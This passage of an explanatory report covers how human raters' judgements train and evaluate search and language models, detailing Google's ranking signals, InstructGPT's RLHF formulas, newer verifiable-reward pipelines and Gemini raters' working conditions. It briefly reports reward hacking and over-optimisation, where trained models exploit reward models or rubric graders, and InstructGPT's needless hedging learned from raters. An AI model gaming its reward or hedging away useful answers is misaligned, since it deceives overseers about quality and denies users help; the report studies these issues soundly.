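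However, training on a measure can also produce real improvement. If the raters are right that a page is helpful, a system that learns to rank it higher becomes more useful as well as scoring better. Google's study of search usage, which found that people searched more when IS rose, suggests that at least some of the gains are real. Oard would need to separate these gains from the artificial ones, for instance by having independent judges compare the two search engines on criteria that neither company had trained on. The public version of his slides contains no such test and no estimate of the size of the exaggeration.

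An error in the measured gap would have to be very large to overturn Fox's conclusion by itself. If half the measured gap were not real, the true gap would be 1.962 points, and the retraining effect would still be only about 6% of it. For user data to explain half of Google's lead, the true gap would have to be 0.226 points, so 94% of the measured gap would have to be error.

Oard's case is stronger on the other number, 0.113, which he argued understates the value of user data because the experiment left so much out. Google chose the six components for their expected effect on the ranking of ordinary links, not on indexing, spelling correction or features such as images and videos. Fox himself had described how a system called Glue combines clicks, hovers, scrolls and swipes to decide whether and where a feature appears on the page. Oard pointed out that Fox never claimed that Google had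 retrained Glue. Yet the version of IS in the experiment counts features as well as links, and gives the most weight to the top position.

The two corrections would reinforce each other. If the true gap were half as large as Fox measured, and the full effect of user data were three times as large, user data's share of the gap would rise from 3% to 17%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the argument about teaching to the test matters more when combined with the others.

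Some benefits of user data would not appear in any retraining experiment. Engineers study users' queries to find weaknesses in search and think of improvements. John Giannandrea, a former head of search at Google who had moved to Apple, agreed in his testimony that more queries give engineers more opportunities to do this. When a lawyer suggested that innovation might account for the other 97% of the gap, Fox replied that he didn't know what the other parts were, but that they did not come from user interaction data. The experiment can't support that last claim, because it measured only what six components lose when they train on less user data, not where their designers got their ideas.

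Fox's result may also understate how much extra clicks would help a rival that has few clicks and no ratings comparable to Google's. If Google kept all its ratings when it reduced the user data for the experiment, the ratings may have made up for some of what the components lost.

So Fox's experiment is good evidence on a narrow question, but it doesn't show that user data contributed little to Google's lead as a whole. Judge Amit Mehta, who decided the case, concluded that user data was important and that RankEmbed models trained partly on clicks had directly contributed to Google's advantage in quality.

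Mehta ordered Google to share with qualified competitors the click and query data behind Glue and RankEmbed, but not the raters' scores. A second opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December, accompanied the final judgment. Google said it would appeal, according to The Current's *The biggest takeaways from the Google search remedies ruling* (2025).

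### What "not directly" could mean

Google's assurance that ratings don't directly affect ranking could mean that a rating never changes the ranking of the page the rater judged. The evidence mostly supports this. None of the testimony or documents describes Google looking up a page's ratings when ranking it. Doing so would also make little sense, since raters have seen only a tiny fraction of the web. If a website's traffic falls after a rater visits, the rating probably isn't the cause.

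But the handbook goes slightly further than the evidence supports. Google tells raters that no single rating can directly affect how a page appears, "nor can it cause specific webpages, websites, or results to move up or down". The second part omits the word "directly", so it rules out indirect effects too. In the example with the links, one rating changed the score of every page, including the one the rater had judged. If two pages were almost exactly tied, a shift like that could swap them. Machine-learning models also tend to fit their training examples more closely than new ones, so RankBrain or DeepRank may have matched the raters' verdicts slightly more closely on the pages they had judged. These effects are probably tiny.

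Ratings did enter training during the period of the trial, so the assurance is false for that period if it is taken to mean that they never do. The evidence comes from the six descriptions by Google's own expert, Nayak's testimony, and the court's findings about RankEmbed. The handbook's sentence about examples also suggests that ratings enter training.

Google seems to have come closest to making this claim outright in Sullivan's reported reply in 2018. The court evidence can't establish whether he was right at the time, because Fox's descriptions of the components come from his June 2022 report and October 2023 testimony. Google may have started training on ratings after Sullivan replied, or he may have understood the question more narrowly than Slegg intended.

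Ratings help Google decide which changes to launch, as Google has said and Nayak confirmed, but by the time of the trial they also trained the systems that Google was launching. An engineer who fitted Navboost's formulas to IS ratings was using raters' judgements before there was any new version to test. A third interpretation, that ratings affect search only through launch decisions, is therefore wrong. Most readers would probably take that interpretation from Sullivan's 2020 post, which contrasts ranking pages with measuring how well the systems work.

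The evidence is less informative about how Google uses ratings today. Nayak said in January 2025 that the company was rethinking its search system from the ground up and giving language models a larger role, so some of the six components may have changed or disappeared. Training on ratings probably continued, because Kim described it less than three weeks later as part of how Google builds most of its signals.

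## How InstructGPT turned contractors' comparisons into a training signal

Outsiders had to use court testimony and notes of calls to piece together how Google used ratings. OpenAI published its process for InstructGPT, a family of language models from 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain whom the company hired, what these people judged, and which formulas turned their judgements into a training signal.

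InstructGPT began as GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word on web pages. GPT-3 wrote fluently but often didn't do what people asked. When the researchers asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments. This was a reasonable prediction, since one assignment often follows another on a web page. InstructGPT wrote a story about the frog. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that the InstructGPT models were the default on its API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

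### The contractors and their material

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. It kept the team small so researchers could answer the contractors' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

Candidates for the job flagged text that might upset people, ranked several answers to the same prompt, and wrote replies to a few sensitive requests. The researchers had done the same flagging and ranking, and they looked for people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. They also graded the written replies, looking for an average of 6 out of 7, and asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge offensive speech about. The cutoffs were soft, and the final choice was partly subjective. Because two of the tests measured agreement with the researchers, the screening favoured candidates who shared OpenAI's view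 of a good answer.

Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Fourteen of the nineteen were under 35, and none was over 64. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair.

Most of the prompts came from customers trying out early InstructGPT models on the Playground, a web page where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from each customer and removed personal information from the training prompts. For the first version, contractors wrote the prompts themselves, because few people were sending plain instructions to GPT-3. More than 96% of the data was in English.

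The prompts formed three training sets:

| Training set | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | Total | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The first row overstates how much the contractors wrote. They often supplied one instruction with several examples, and the researchers combined these in different ways to make several training items.

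### From examples to rankings

The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers the contractors had written. The resulting model could follow instructions reasonably well, and the contractors then ranked its answers.

In the second step, a contractor saw a prompt with four to nine answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults, such as giving harmful advice or failing to follow the instruction. Then they ranked the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed.

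OpenAI used rankings because they yield comparisons quickly. A contractor who ranks four answers A, B, C, D makes six comparisons: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. In general, K answers form K × (K − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so nine answers give 36. At six to 36 pairs per prompt, 33,207 prompts give between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less the ties, which the researchers dropped.

These pairs contain less information than 36 independent comparisons would, because a contractor who misunderstands the prompt may get all of them wrong. The pairs also caused a problem in training when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset. Each answer from a ranking of nine appeared eight times, and after a single pass the reward model had fitted the training data too closely and predicted new comparisons badly. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

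### The reward model's formula

The reward model gives each answer a number, r. To turn two of these numbers into a prediction about raters, the researchers used the same S-shaped curve that Google's engineers fitted to their signals:

probability that a rater prefers answer 1 = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Training then minimises a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted what the rater chose:

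loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The log is the natural logarithm, and the researchers average the loss over all the pairs from a prompt.

One of the illustrative prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Suppose the reward model gives one answer a reward of 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a rater will prefer the first answer. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37 if the rater prefers the first answer and −log 0.31 = 1.17 if the rater prefers the second. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which widens the gap between the two rewards in the first case and narrows it in the second.

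The adjustment is larger when the model gave the rater's choice a lower probability. For this loss, the push on the gap equals the probability the model gave to the answer the rater didn't choose, which is 0.31 when the rater agrees with the model and 0.69 when the rater disagrees. If 69 out of 100 raters judging pairs like this one prefer the first answer, they push the gap wider with a total force of 69 × 0.31 = 21.4, and the other 31 push it narrower with 31 × 0.69 = 21.4. The two cancel, so the gap stays at 0.8.

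The gap therefore reflects how consistently raters prefer one answer, which can differ from how much better the answer is. If nearly everyone slightly prefers a friendly opening line, the reward model learns a large gap for friendly openings. If only half the raters notice a serious error in one answer and the rest choose at random, the answer without the error wins 75% of the time, and the gap is only 1.1.

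Only differences between rewards affect the loss, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would work as well as 1.2 and 0.4. The researchers shifted the scale so that the contractors' own written answers had an average reward of 0.

OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, although the largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion. A larger reward model might have predicted the contractors' choices more accurately, but its training was unstable.

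### Training against the reward

In the third step, the language model wrote answers to the 31,144 remaining prompts, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted it according to the reward model's scores. The language model wrote about 256,000 answers over a full run, or roughly eight per prompt.

That is about as many answers as the contractors had ranked, which was between 133,000 and 299,000 (four to nine for each of 33,207 prompts). The reward model saved the contractors work because OpenAI could reuse it. OpenAI trained models of three sizes and tried many settings, and the same reward model could score every run without a contractor reading another answer.

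The language model did not simply maximise the reward. The full objective was:

average of [ r(x, y) − β × log( π_RL(y | x) ÷ π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ × average of log π_RL(web text)

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the model in training writes that answer, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the starting model, trained only on written examples, would write it. The middle term penalizes the model in training for drifting from the starting model, and β, which the researchers set to 0.02, controls the strength of the penalty.

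If training makes an answer 1,000 times as likely as it was under the starting model, the penalty is 0.02 times the natural log of 1,000 (6.9), or 0.14, so an answer with a reward of 1.2 counts as 1.06. The penalty is mild, but the change in the model is also small. In an answer of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), making each token about 7% more likely makes the whole answer 1,000 times as likely. A model that writes very differently from the starting model can make an answer billions of times as likely, which makes the penalty large enough to matter.

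The penalty keeps the answers close to the ones the contractors ranked, most of which came from models trained on written examples. Without it, the language model could find strange answers that the reward model overrates, which is called over-optimisation. When the researchers varied β, people gave poor scores to models trained with a β of 0 and to models trained with a β of 2, which made the penalty 100 times its usual strength. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

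The last term in the objective counters a side effect of reinforcement learning: models trained on rewards alone did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers mixed in ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data and rewarded the model for still predicting it well, with the term's weight, γ, set to 27.8. This reversed most of the decline and had little effect on how raters judged the answers. Strengthening the drift penalty did not reverse the decline, even at 100 times the usual strength.

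### The same raters as judges

The contractors who supplied the training data also judged the finished models. On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points). They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers, which improves its performance. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

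The contractors' comparisons were used for selection as well as training, because the researchers used the reward model as an automatic rater when preparing models for the test. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for good examples to put in GPT-3's prompt, and the candidate with the best reward model score was used. The researchers also used the reward model to choose the final version of the model trained on written examples.

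This arrangement is open to Oard's complaint about Google, that it was "teaching to the test". OpenAI did at least instruct its raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A model that had only learned to satisfy the training instructions would have had some trouble in the evaluation. But both sets of instructions came from the same researchers, and many of the same people applied them.

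The researchers suspect that InstructGPT hedges too much because they told raters to reward humility about what can be known. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed factors that might affect it. Raters who had learned to reward caution might well have approved of this answer, so the researchers could not identify the fault from the model's win rates.

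Tests that don't depend on raters' preferences are therefore useful. On TruthfulQA, a public set of questions designed to elicit common myths, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The exception was the smallest InstructGPT model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, even though raters preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3. It also produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt explicitly asked for it, as one would expect from training that put helpfulness first.

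### What the held-out raters showed

To test whether InstructGPT appealed only to the contractors who produced its training data, OpenAI hired a second group who had produced none. They came from the same vendors but didn't take the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors did.

The researchers also tested the reward model this way. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the comparisons from four, and checked its predictions against the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of new contractors 69.6% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so most of what the reward models had learned also applied to new contractors.

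Raters disagree with each other, so such predictions cannot be right 100% of the time. Pairs of the original contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, and pairs of held-out raters agreed 77.3% of the time. The original contractors might have been expected to agree more, because they had passed a test of ranking answers as the researchers did. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A reward model that is right about 70% of the time therefore predicts a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor would.

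These results make it unlikely that InstructGPT's win rates came from the quirks of 40 people, but they don't show that other kinds of people would agree. The held-out raters came from the same two vendors and were probably similar in age, background and reasons for doing the work. Both groups could also have made the same mistakes, as Google's raters could. Ratings from the customers who wrote the prompts would have been a stronger test, since the raters could only guess what those customers wanted. So would ratings from specialists who could check the answers.

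Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT was fitted to the preferences of a particular group of contractors, working under the researchers' instructions on prompts from a particular set of customers. OpenAI had started its customer waiting list with its own employees, which skewed the customers towards those employees' contacts. Most comparisons had only one rater, to save money, so the data rarely show where contractors would have disagreed. When they do disagree, training favours the majority, even if an answer mainly affects people in the minority.

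### Where a single comparison goes

The researchers trained the reward model on each ranking only once, going through the 33,207 prompts in batches of 64, which takes about 519 updates. Each update averaged up to 2,304 comparisons and slightly shifted the parameters used to score every answer to every prompt. The finished reward model then guided about 4,000 updates to the language model. Nobody could tell which part of an answer shown to a customer came from a particular comparison, because the comparison's effect had passed through both sets of updates.

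Search ratings are easier to trace than InstructGPT's comparisons. The rater judges a page that already exists and stays on the web afterwards, and Google can look up whether anyone rated it. Once ratings have trained a model such as RankEmbed, they are as hard to trace as the comparisons, but the model still only reorders existing pages, while InstructGPT generates a new answer each time.

Google's engineers could adjust most of their signals by hand, but the reward model has no such setting for hedging or length. The pumpkin answer shows about how far a model's behavior can be traced. The researchers could only suspect that a general habit came from an instruction given to all the raters.

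### How much training still rests on human comparisons

In InstructGPT's third step, every reward came from a model of raters' preferences. In most of the reinforcement learning that developers describe in recent technical reports, a program checks the model's output instead, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or by running tests on code. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Human comparisons are still used, mostly in training for conversation, where there is no answer to check against.

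*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a small model, lists about 350,000 tasks for the training stage with verifiable rewards, counted before the team removed those that the model already solved every time. They include 135,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly on science, 121,000 maths problems, 22,000 programming problems, and 690 office tasks such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. Another language model judges the answers for about 15,000 tasks, and programs check the rest. These counts are only a rough guide to the tasks' influence, because the team controlled how often each kind appeared in training.

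NVIDIA then ran a separate RLHF stage for the same model. It trained the reward model for this stage on comparisons by HelpSteer3's paid raters, on synthetic safety examples, and on votes by unpaid users of Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots.

This reward model, which doesn't use InstructGPT's formula, is a large language model that reads two answers and writes out its reasoning about their strengths and weaknesses. It then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning too, checking its predictions against the human ratings. If the human scores were 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the model predicted 3 and 2 with a ranking of 3, its reward was −2 because it was off by one on the first score and by one on the ranking.

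The chatbot wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the trained reward model compared them in pairs. Comparing every possible pair would have taken 120 comparisons. To save computing time, NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and had the reward model compare each one only with the next, which took 16.

Other reports from NVIDIA describe a similar division. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), verifiable rewards are "the primary training stage", and RLHF comes later to improve the quality of interaction. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the human data and reward-model method from the Nano model. A developer can pay for ratings once and train several models on them, much as researchers reused Cranfield's relevance judgements for decades. The Cascade 2 team also found that applying RLHF to answers both with and without written reasoning made the model so much worse at following instructions that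 it could not fully recover its gains from verifiable rewards. They therefore used RLHF only for answers with reasoning.

In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), chat and safety share a single verifiable-reward stage with maths and code. More than ten specialised models then act as teachers for the final one. Preferences also enter earlier, at the imitation step, where a reward model picks the best of several machine-written chat answers for the new model to copy. In InstructGPT's first step, people wrote the answers that the model copied.

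Chinese developers have made different choices. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes one reward system for checkable tasks and another for the rest. The second uses a reward model trained on preference pairs with much the same log-sigmoid loss that OpenAI used. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules with two kinds of reward model, and adds answers written by human experts as examples of style. Its developers found that training only on machine-written text made the model verbose and formulaic.

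*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest in replacing comparisons. DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output a single number because, it says, they need extensive human annotation. For tasks that a program can't check, the language model itself grades answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. The company says people supplied "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", and it considers the results superior.

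A rubric makes the standard explicit but still only approximates what people want. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained with a weak grader kept getting higher scores from that grader while their scores from a panel of reference graders stopped improving.

Training with fewer human comparisons can still take as much human work. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) tests five sets of tasks that experts built for the data vendor Surge AI, on subjects including software engineering, charts and business documents. Training on the software tasks raised the model's score on a programming benchmark from 86.9% to 92.1%. The experts designed the problems, and the training algorithm could then reuse each one repeatedly without asking anyone which of two answers was better.

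## The contractors who rate Gemini and AI Overviews

OpenAI described in detail how contractors' comparisons trained InstructGPT. Much less is public about the people who rate Gemini, Google's family of language models. Gemini powers a chatbot of the same name and AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above many search results. Google used human feedback to train Gemini and also pays vendors whose workers rate Gemini's answers. Outsiders don't know whether those workers' ratings were used in the training.

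### The people and their working conditions

Google already relied on vendors to review answers from Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. In 2023 Bloomberg interviewed workers at two of them, Appen and Accenture. According to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, thousands of contractors reviewed Bard's answers, some for as little as $14 an hour. OSNews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked*, which also draws on Bloomberg's interviews, adds that the workers judged answers about medication doses and state laws without specific expertise. Some tasks had a three-minute deadline, which would leave a rater about one minute to check a 500-word answer after spending about two minutes reading it.

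Later reporting has mostly concerned GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. In June 2024 The Christian Science Monitor spoke to half a dozen people who had worked there. One of them, Dr. Harbin, a prompt engineer on Gemini, compared the job to marking a high-school student's paper plagiarised from the internet.

The Guardian published interviews with GlobalLogic raters in September 2025 and described two tiers of worker, generalist raters and "super raters" with more specialised knowledge. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which summarises the Guardian's findings, GlobalLogic had contracted thousands of raters in the United States at $16 to $21 an hour. One rater felt pressure to work faster while handling material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She pictured someone who had just been diagnosed sitting in a car and googling the text she was editing.

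The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed a broader group of 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for the CWA report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for waiting.

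Many vendors assign each task an average estimated time. More than half of the workers with such a target felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained to do.

The survey covers workers at several contractors, so its figures aren't specific to GlobalLogic. A union that campaigns on working conditions may also hear more from unhappy workers. But the survey does quote Google raters, including a search rater at the vendor Telus and an anonymous writing evaluator at GlobalLogic, who told CWA about being "treated like a robot".

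### The skipping rule

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that GlobalLogic's Gemini raters could no longer skip questions they weren't qualified to judge. Under the earlier guidelines, they were supposed to skip any prompt that needed critical expertise they lacked, for example in coding or maths. A rater with no scientific background could skip a question about cardiology, and someone better qualified might then get it. Android Authority considered the earlier rule a sensible way to limit non-experts' influence on Gemini.

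Google then changed the rule, and GlobalLogic passed the change on to its workers, according to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new wording: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could now skip a task only if a large part of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and they needed to sign a consent form before rating it.

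One contractor objected that the point of skipping a task had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Google's search raters can still return such tasks.

After Engadget published its article, Google said that raters judge style, format and other factors as well as content. A spokesperson added that the new rule wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were only rating the parts they understood. For example, a rater who knows nothing about a subject could still report a formatting problem.

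A rater with no medical training can judge an answer's formatting, for example by noticing that a table of drug doses has lost half its columns. But Techzine reports that the contractors also judge truthfulness, and a single rating for the whole answer would combine the two. A rater who likes the table but can't check the doses may rate the answer as good.

Google also mentioned FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week. It tests whether a model's answers accurately reflect material supplied with the question and are detailed enough to be useful. It could detect a chatbot misreporting a medical leaflet it was given, but not a mistake in the leaflet itself or in an answer the chatbot gave without supplied text.

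### How much damage a non-expert's rating can do

Suppose a developer compares two versions of a chatbot on 1,000 medical questions, with one rater for each question. The new version writes more smoothly but makes more mistakes, so experts prefer it on only 40% of the questions. If non-experts can skip questions, experts eventually judge all 1,000, and the developer records a win rate of 40%. If they can't skip, non-experts might judge 700 and experts the other 300.

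If the non-experts guess at random, half of their ratings favour the new version:

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 50% = 47%

The old version still wins, but by much less than it should. The chance that luck would produce a tie or a win for the new version is only about 3% with 1,000 ratings, but about 20% with 200. More ratings would reduce that risk, but the average would stay at 47%.

Non-experts may not guess at random, however, because the tone and layout of an answer can sway them even when they can't check its content. While Google was building the Search Generative Experience (SGE), the forerunner of AI Overviews, human evaluators were more likely to trust fluent, conversational answers and less likely to catch errors in them, according to Google's explainer, *A new way to search with generative AI* (Venkatachary, 2023). Giving the models more freedom to write in this style also made them less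 accurate.

The explainer includes no figures, so suppose that smooth writing leads the non-experts to prefer the new version on 60% of their questions:

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 54%

Now the less accurate version wins. More ratings from the same mix of people would make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

If the developer uses the ratings only to measure quality, mistaken ratings make a number in a report misleading but don't change the chatbot people use. The developer still has the questions and both sets of answers, so it can correct the number by paying doctors to rate the answers again.

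If the developer uses the result to decide what to launch, users get the less accurate version. They may ask it about drug doses for months before anyone notices the problem. But the developer can still go back to the old version.

Training can spread the error to subjects the raters never judged. With InstructGPT's formula, the reward model learns a gap between two kinds of answer from how often raters prefer one of them. The gap is the natural log of the odds:

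- Experts only: log(0.40 ÷ 0.60) = −0.41
- Experts and guessers: log(0.47 ÷ 0.53) = −0.12
- Experts and raters swayed by style: log(0.54 ÷ 0.46) = +0.16

A negative gap means that the reward model penalises the smoother, less accurate answers. When raters guess, the penalty shrinks by about 70%. When they are biased towards smooth writing, it becomes a reward, and reinforcement learning then makes such answers more likely. The reward model may have learned only that smooth writing is good. If so, it will reward the same style in answers about tax law or plumbing. To repair the reward model, the developer would have to work out which ratings caused the problem and then retrain, because going back to an older chatbot would not fix it.

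The notes that GlobalLogic's raters had to add could prevent some of this. In the example, a developer who discarded every rating with a note would be left with the 300 expert ratings and the correct win rate of 40%. However, this works only if raters realise that they lack the necessary expertise. Someone who has read a little about heart disease may give a confident rating without a note. There is also no public evidence of what Google did with the notes.

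### What Google says the ratings are for

Google told Engadget in December 2024 that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that, taken together, they help the company measure how well its systems work. The wording is close to Google's assurance about search ratings, which can mean at least three different things.

Google had been more forthcoming about SGE. According to Venkatachary, search raters helped measure the quality of SGE's output, and their ratings "do not directly impact SGE's output, but are used to train the LLMs" (large language models). Because Google denied a direct effect and confirmed training in the same sentence, its later denials of a direct effect can't be taken as denials of training.

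But the 2023 sentence doesn't establish what happened to GlobalLogic's ratings, because it is about search raters. SGE also ran on different models: a version of MUM, an older Google search model, and PaLM 2, Gemini's predecessor.

The best evidence about Gemini comes from Google's technical documents. The December 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models describes a process much like InstructGPT's. Google trained the models on example answers, collected human feedback that included preferences between candidate answers, trained reward models on that feedback, and then used RLHF. Google's 2025 model cards for Gemini 2.5, short documents that summarise how Google built and tested the models, also list human preference data among the training material. So human judgements helped train Gemini, but these documents don't establish that GlobalLogic's raters supplied any of them.

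This kind of training would also let Google say that ratings don't directly affect Gemini, even if it used every rating to train a reward model. The ratings change the reward model's parameters, and the reward model's scores then change Gemini's parameters.

In September 2025 a spokesperson gave the Guardian a slightly broader denial, saying that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models" (quoted in Futurism). This is true on any reading if GlobalLogic's ratings were never used in training. If they trained a reward model, it is true only if "models" means finished products such as Gemini, because a reward model is itself a model.

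Google's descriptions of AI Overviews have also changed. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (March 2025) covers some of the same topics as the SGE explainer. It mentions the search rating programme and side-by-side tests only as ways of testing AI Overviews before launch.

| Date | Ratings the statement covers | What Google denied | Use that Google described |
|---|---|---|---|
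| October 2023 | Search raters' ratings of SGE | Direct impact on SGE's output | Measuring quality and training language models |
| December 2024 | Ratings across many Google products | Direct impact on its algorithms | Measuring how well its systems work |
| March 2025 | Ratings of AI Overviews | Nothing | Testing before launch |
| September 2025 | Quality raters' feedback on Google's products | Direct impact on its algorithms or models | Measuring how well its systems work |

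Only the first statement mentions training. The people who wrote about AI Overviews probably knew of it. An internal Google draft, *How AI Overviews in Search Work*, became an exhibit in the antitrust case. According to a note at the top, most of the content came from the SGE explainer and from statements already approved for the press. Much of the draft's wording reappears in the March 2025 paper.

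A smaller change suggests the same thing. In 2023 Google said it used human input when training SGE's outputs, with a focus on "length, format and clarity". A 2025 list of things Google measures includes the same three attributes, along with factuality.

Google may have stopped training on these ratings, or it may have decided that a short paper for the public didn't need the detail. The second explanation fits how Google describes search, since its shorter statements there leave out the handbook's sentence about examples. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* is also unclear. It says Google uses human reviews and user feedback to "evaluate and improve" its results, and "improve" could refer to training or to engineers fixing faults.

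The woman who handled the chemotherapy material said she was editing it, which hints that her work may have been used for training. An edited answer is of little use for measuring how good the original was, but it gives a model an example to imitate. It isn't clear from her remark where her edits went, though, and she may have been using the word "editing" loosely.

Workers' own beliefs are weaker evidence. In the CWA survey, 52% thought they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought they were training it to replace their own. But raters can't tell from the screen how a company will use their ratings. The rules TechCrunch quoted cover how to judge an answer, but not what happens to the rating afterwards.

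More specific evidence came in September 2025, when WIRED reported seeing internal documents which suggested that GlobalLogic was using its human raters to train a system to rate answers automatically. If so, their ratings did enter training, but for an automatic rater and not necessarily for Gemini. Google could still use the automatic rater to score Gemini's answers during training, in which case the human raters' judgements would influence Gemini indirectly, along with any preference for smooth writing that the automatic rater had learned from them. The discussion of Bing's relevance labels covers how well such systems match human judgement.

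According to Allwork.Space's *Hundreds Of Google AI Workers Fired As Company Clamps Down On Organizing* (2025), more than 200 Google AI evaluators lost their jobs without warning during a dispute over pay and conditions. Contractors alleged that the layoffs were retaliation for union activity and feared AI systems would replace them.

### How search raters judge AI Overviews

Google's search raters also judge AI-generated answers. The September 2025 edition of their handbook adds three examples that show an AI Overview. Haynes (2025) points out in *Google quality raters now rate AI Overviews* that one gets Slightly Meets on the Needs Met scale and the other two get Fails to Meet, the lowest grade. These examples should discourage raters from assuming that an answer is good just because Google generated it.

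Raters score AI Overviews on Google's existing scales. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025), the AI Overview examples in the guidelines resemble existing ones for featured snippets (extracts from web pages) and knowledge panels (boxes of facts). The same edition of the guidelines also names elections and voting among the "Your Money or Your Life" topics, for which Google applies stricter standards.

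An AI Overview could have a large effect on a query's IS score if it counts like any other feature in the first position, which had 44% of the weight at the time of the antitrust trial. Google hasn't confirmed that it scores AI Overviews this way. In the earlier example of [symptoms of dehydration], the results scored about 62 without an overview. If an overview took the first position and pushed everything else down one place, the score would rise to about 78 if the overview were excellent and fall to about 35 if it were useless.

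A useless overview therefore lowers this query's score by 27 points, while an excellent one raises it by only 16, because the first link was already very good. If every overview were either excellent or useless, Google would need about 63% of them to be excellent to keep the average score on queries like this one from falling. That would be a reason to omit an overview when its quality is in doubt. Google says it does something similar, aiming to show overviews only when it has high confidence in them and they add something to the ordinary results.

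These scores depend on raters noticing when an overview is wrong, which is in one respect harder than judging an ordinary web page. A rater can look up the reputation of a page's website and author, but an overview has neither. It does link to pages that are supposed to support it, but Venkatachary lists cases in which SGE found an appropriate source and misstated it slightly, which changed the meaning. Suppose a medical page says that adults should take no more than eight tablets a day, and the overview says that they should take eight. The overview reads well and links to a reputable page, so a rater will catch the mistake only by opening that page and comparing the two sentences.

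Google describes another way to improve accuracy in AI Mode, a more conversational version of search that it began testing in March 2025. During reinforcement learning, it rewards the model for statements that the model "knows are more likely to be accurate" and that its source material supports. Google doesn't explain how it calculates this reward or whether human ratings helped set it.

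## How many raters a reliable comparison needs

One rater may notice that an AI Overview has misstated a drug dose, while another gives the same overview a high grade. A developer can find such disagreements only if it pays for several ratings of each answer, which leaves less money for testing other answers.

### Agreement corrected for chance

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is how often two raters give the same judgement. Suppose two raters label 100 chatbot answers safe or unsafe. They agree that 40 are safe and 30 are unsafe. They disagree about the other 30, with each rater choosing safe for 15 of them. Their raw agreement is 70%.

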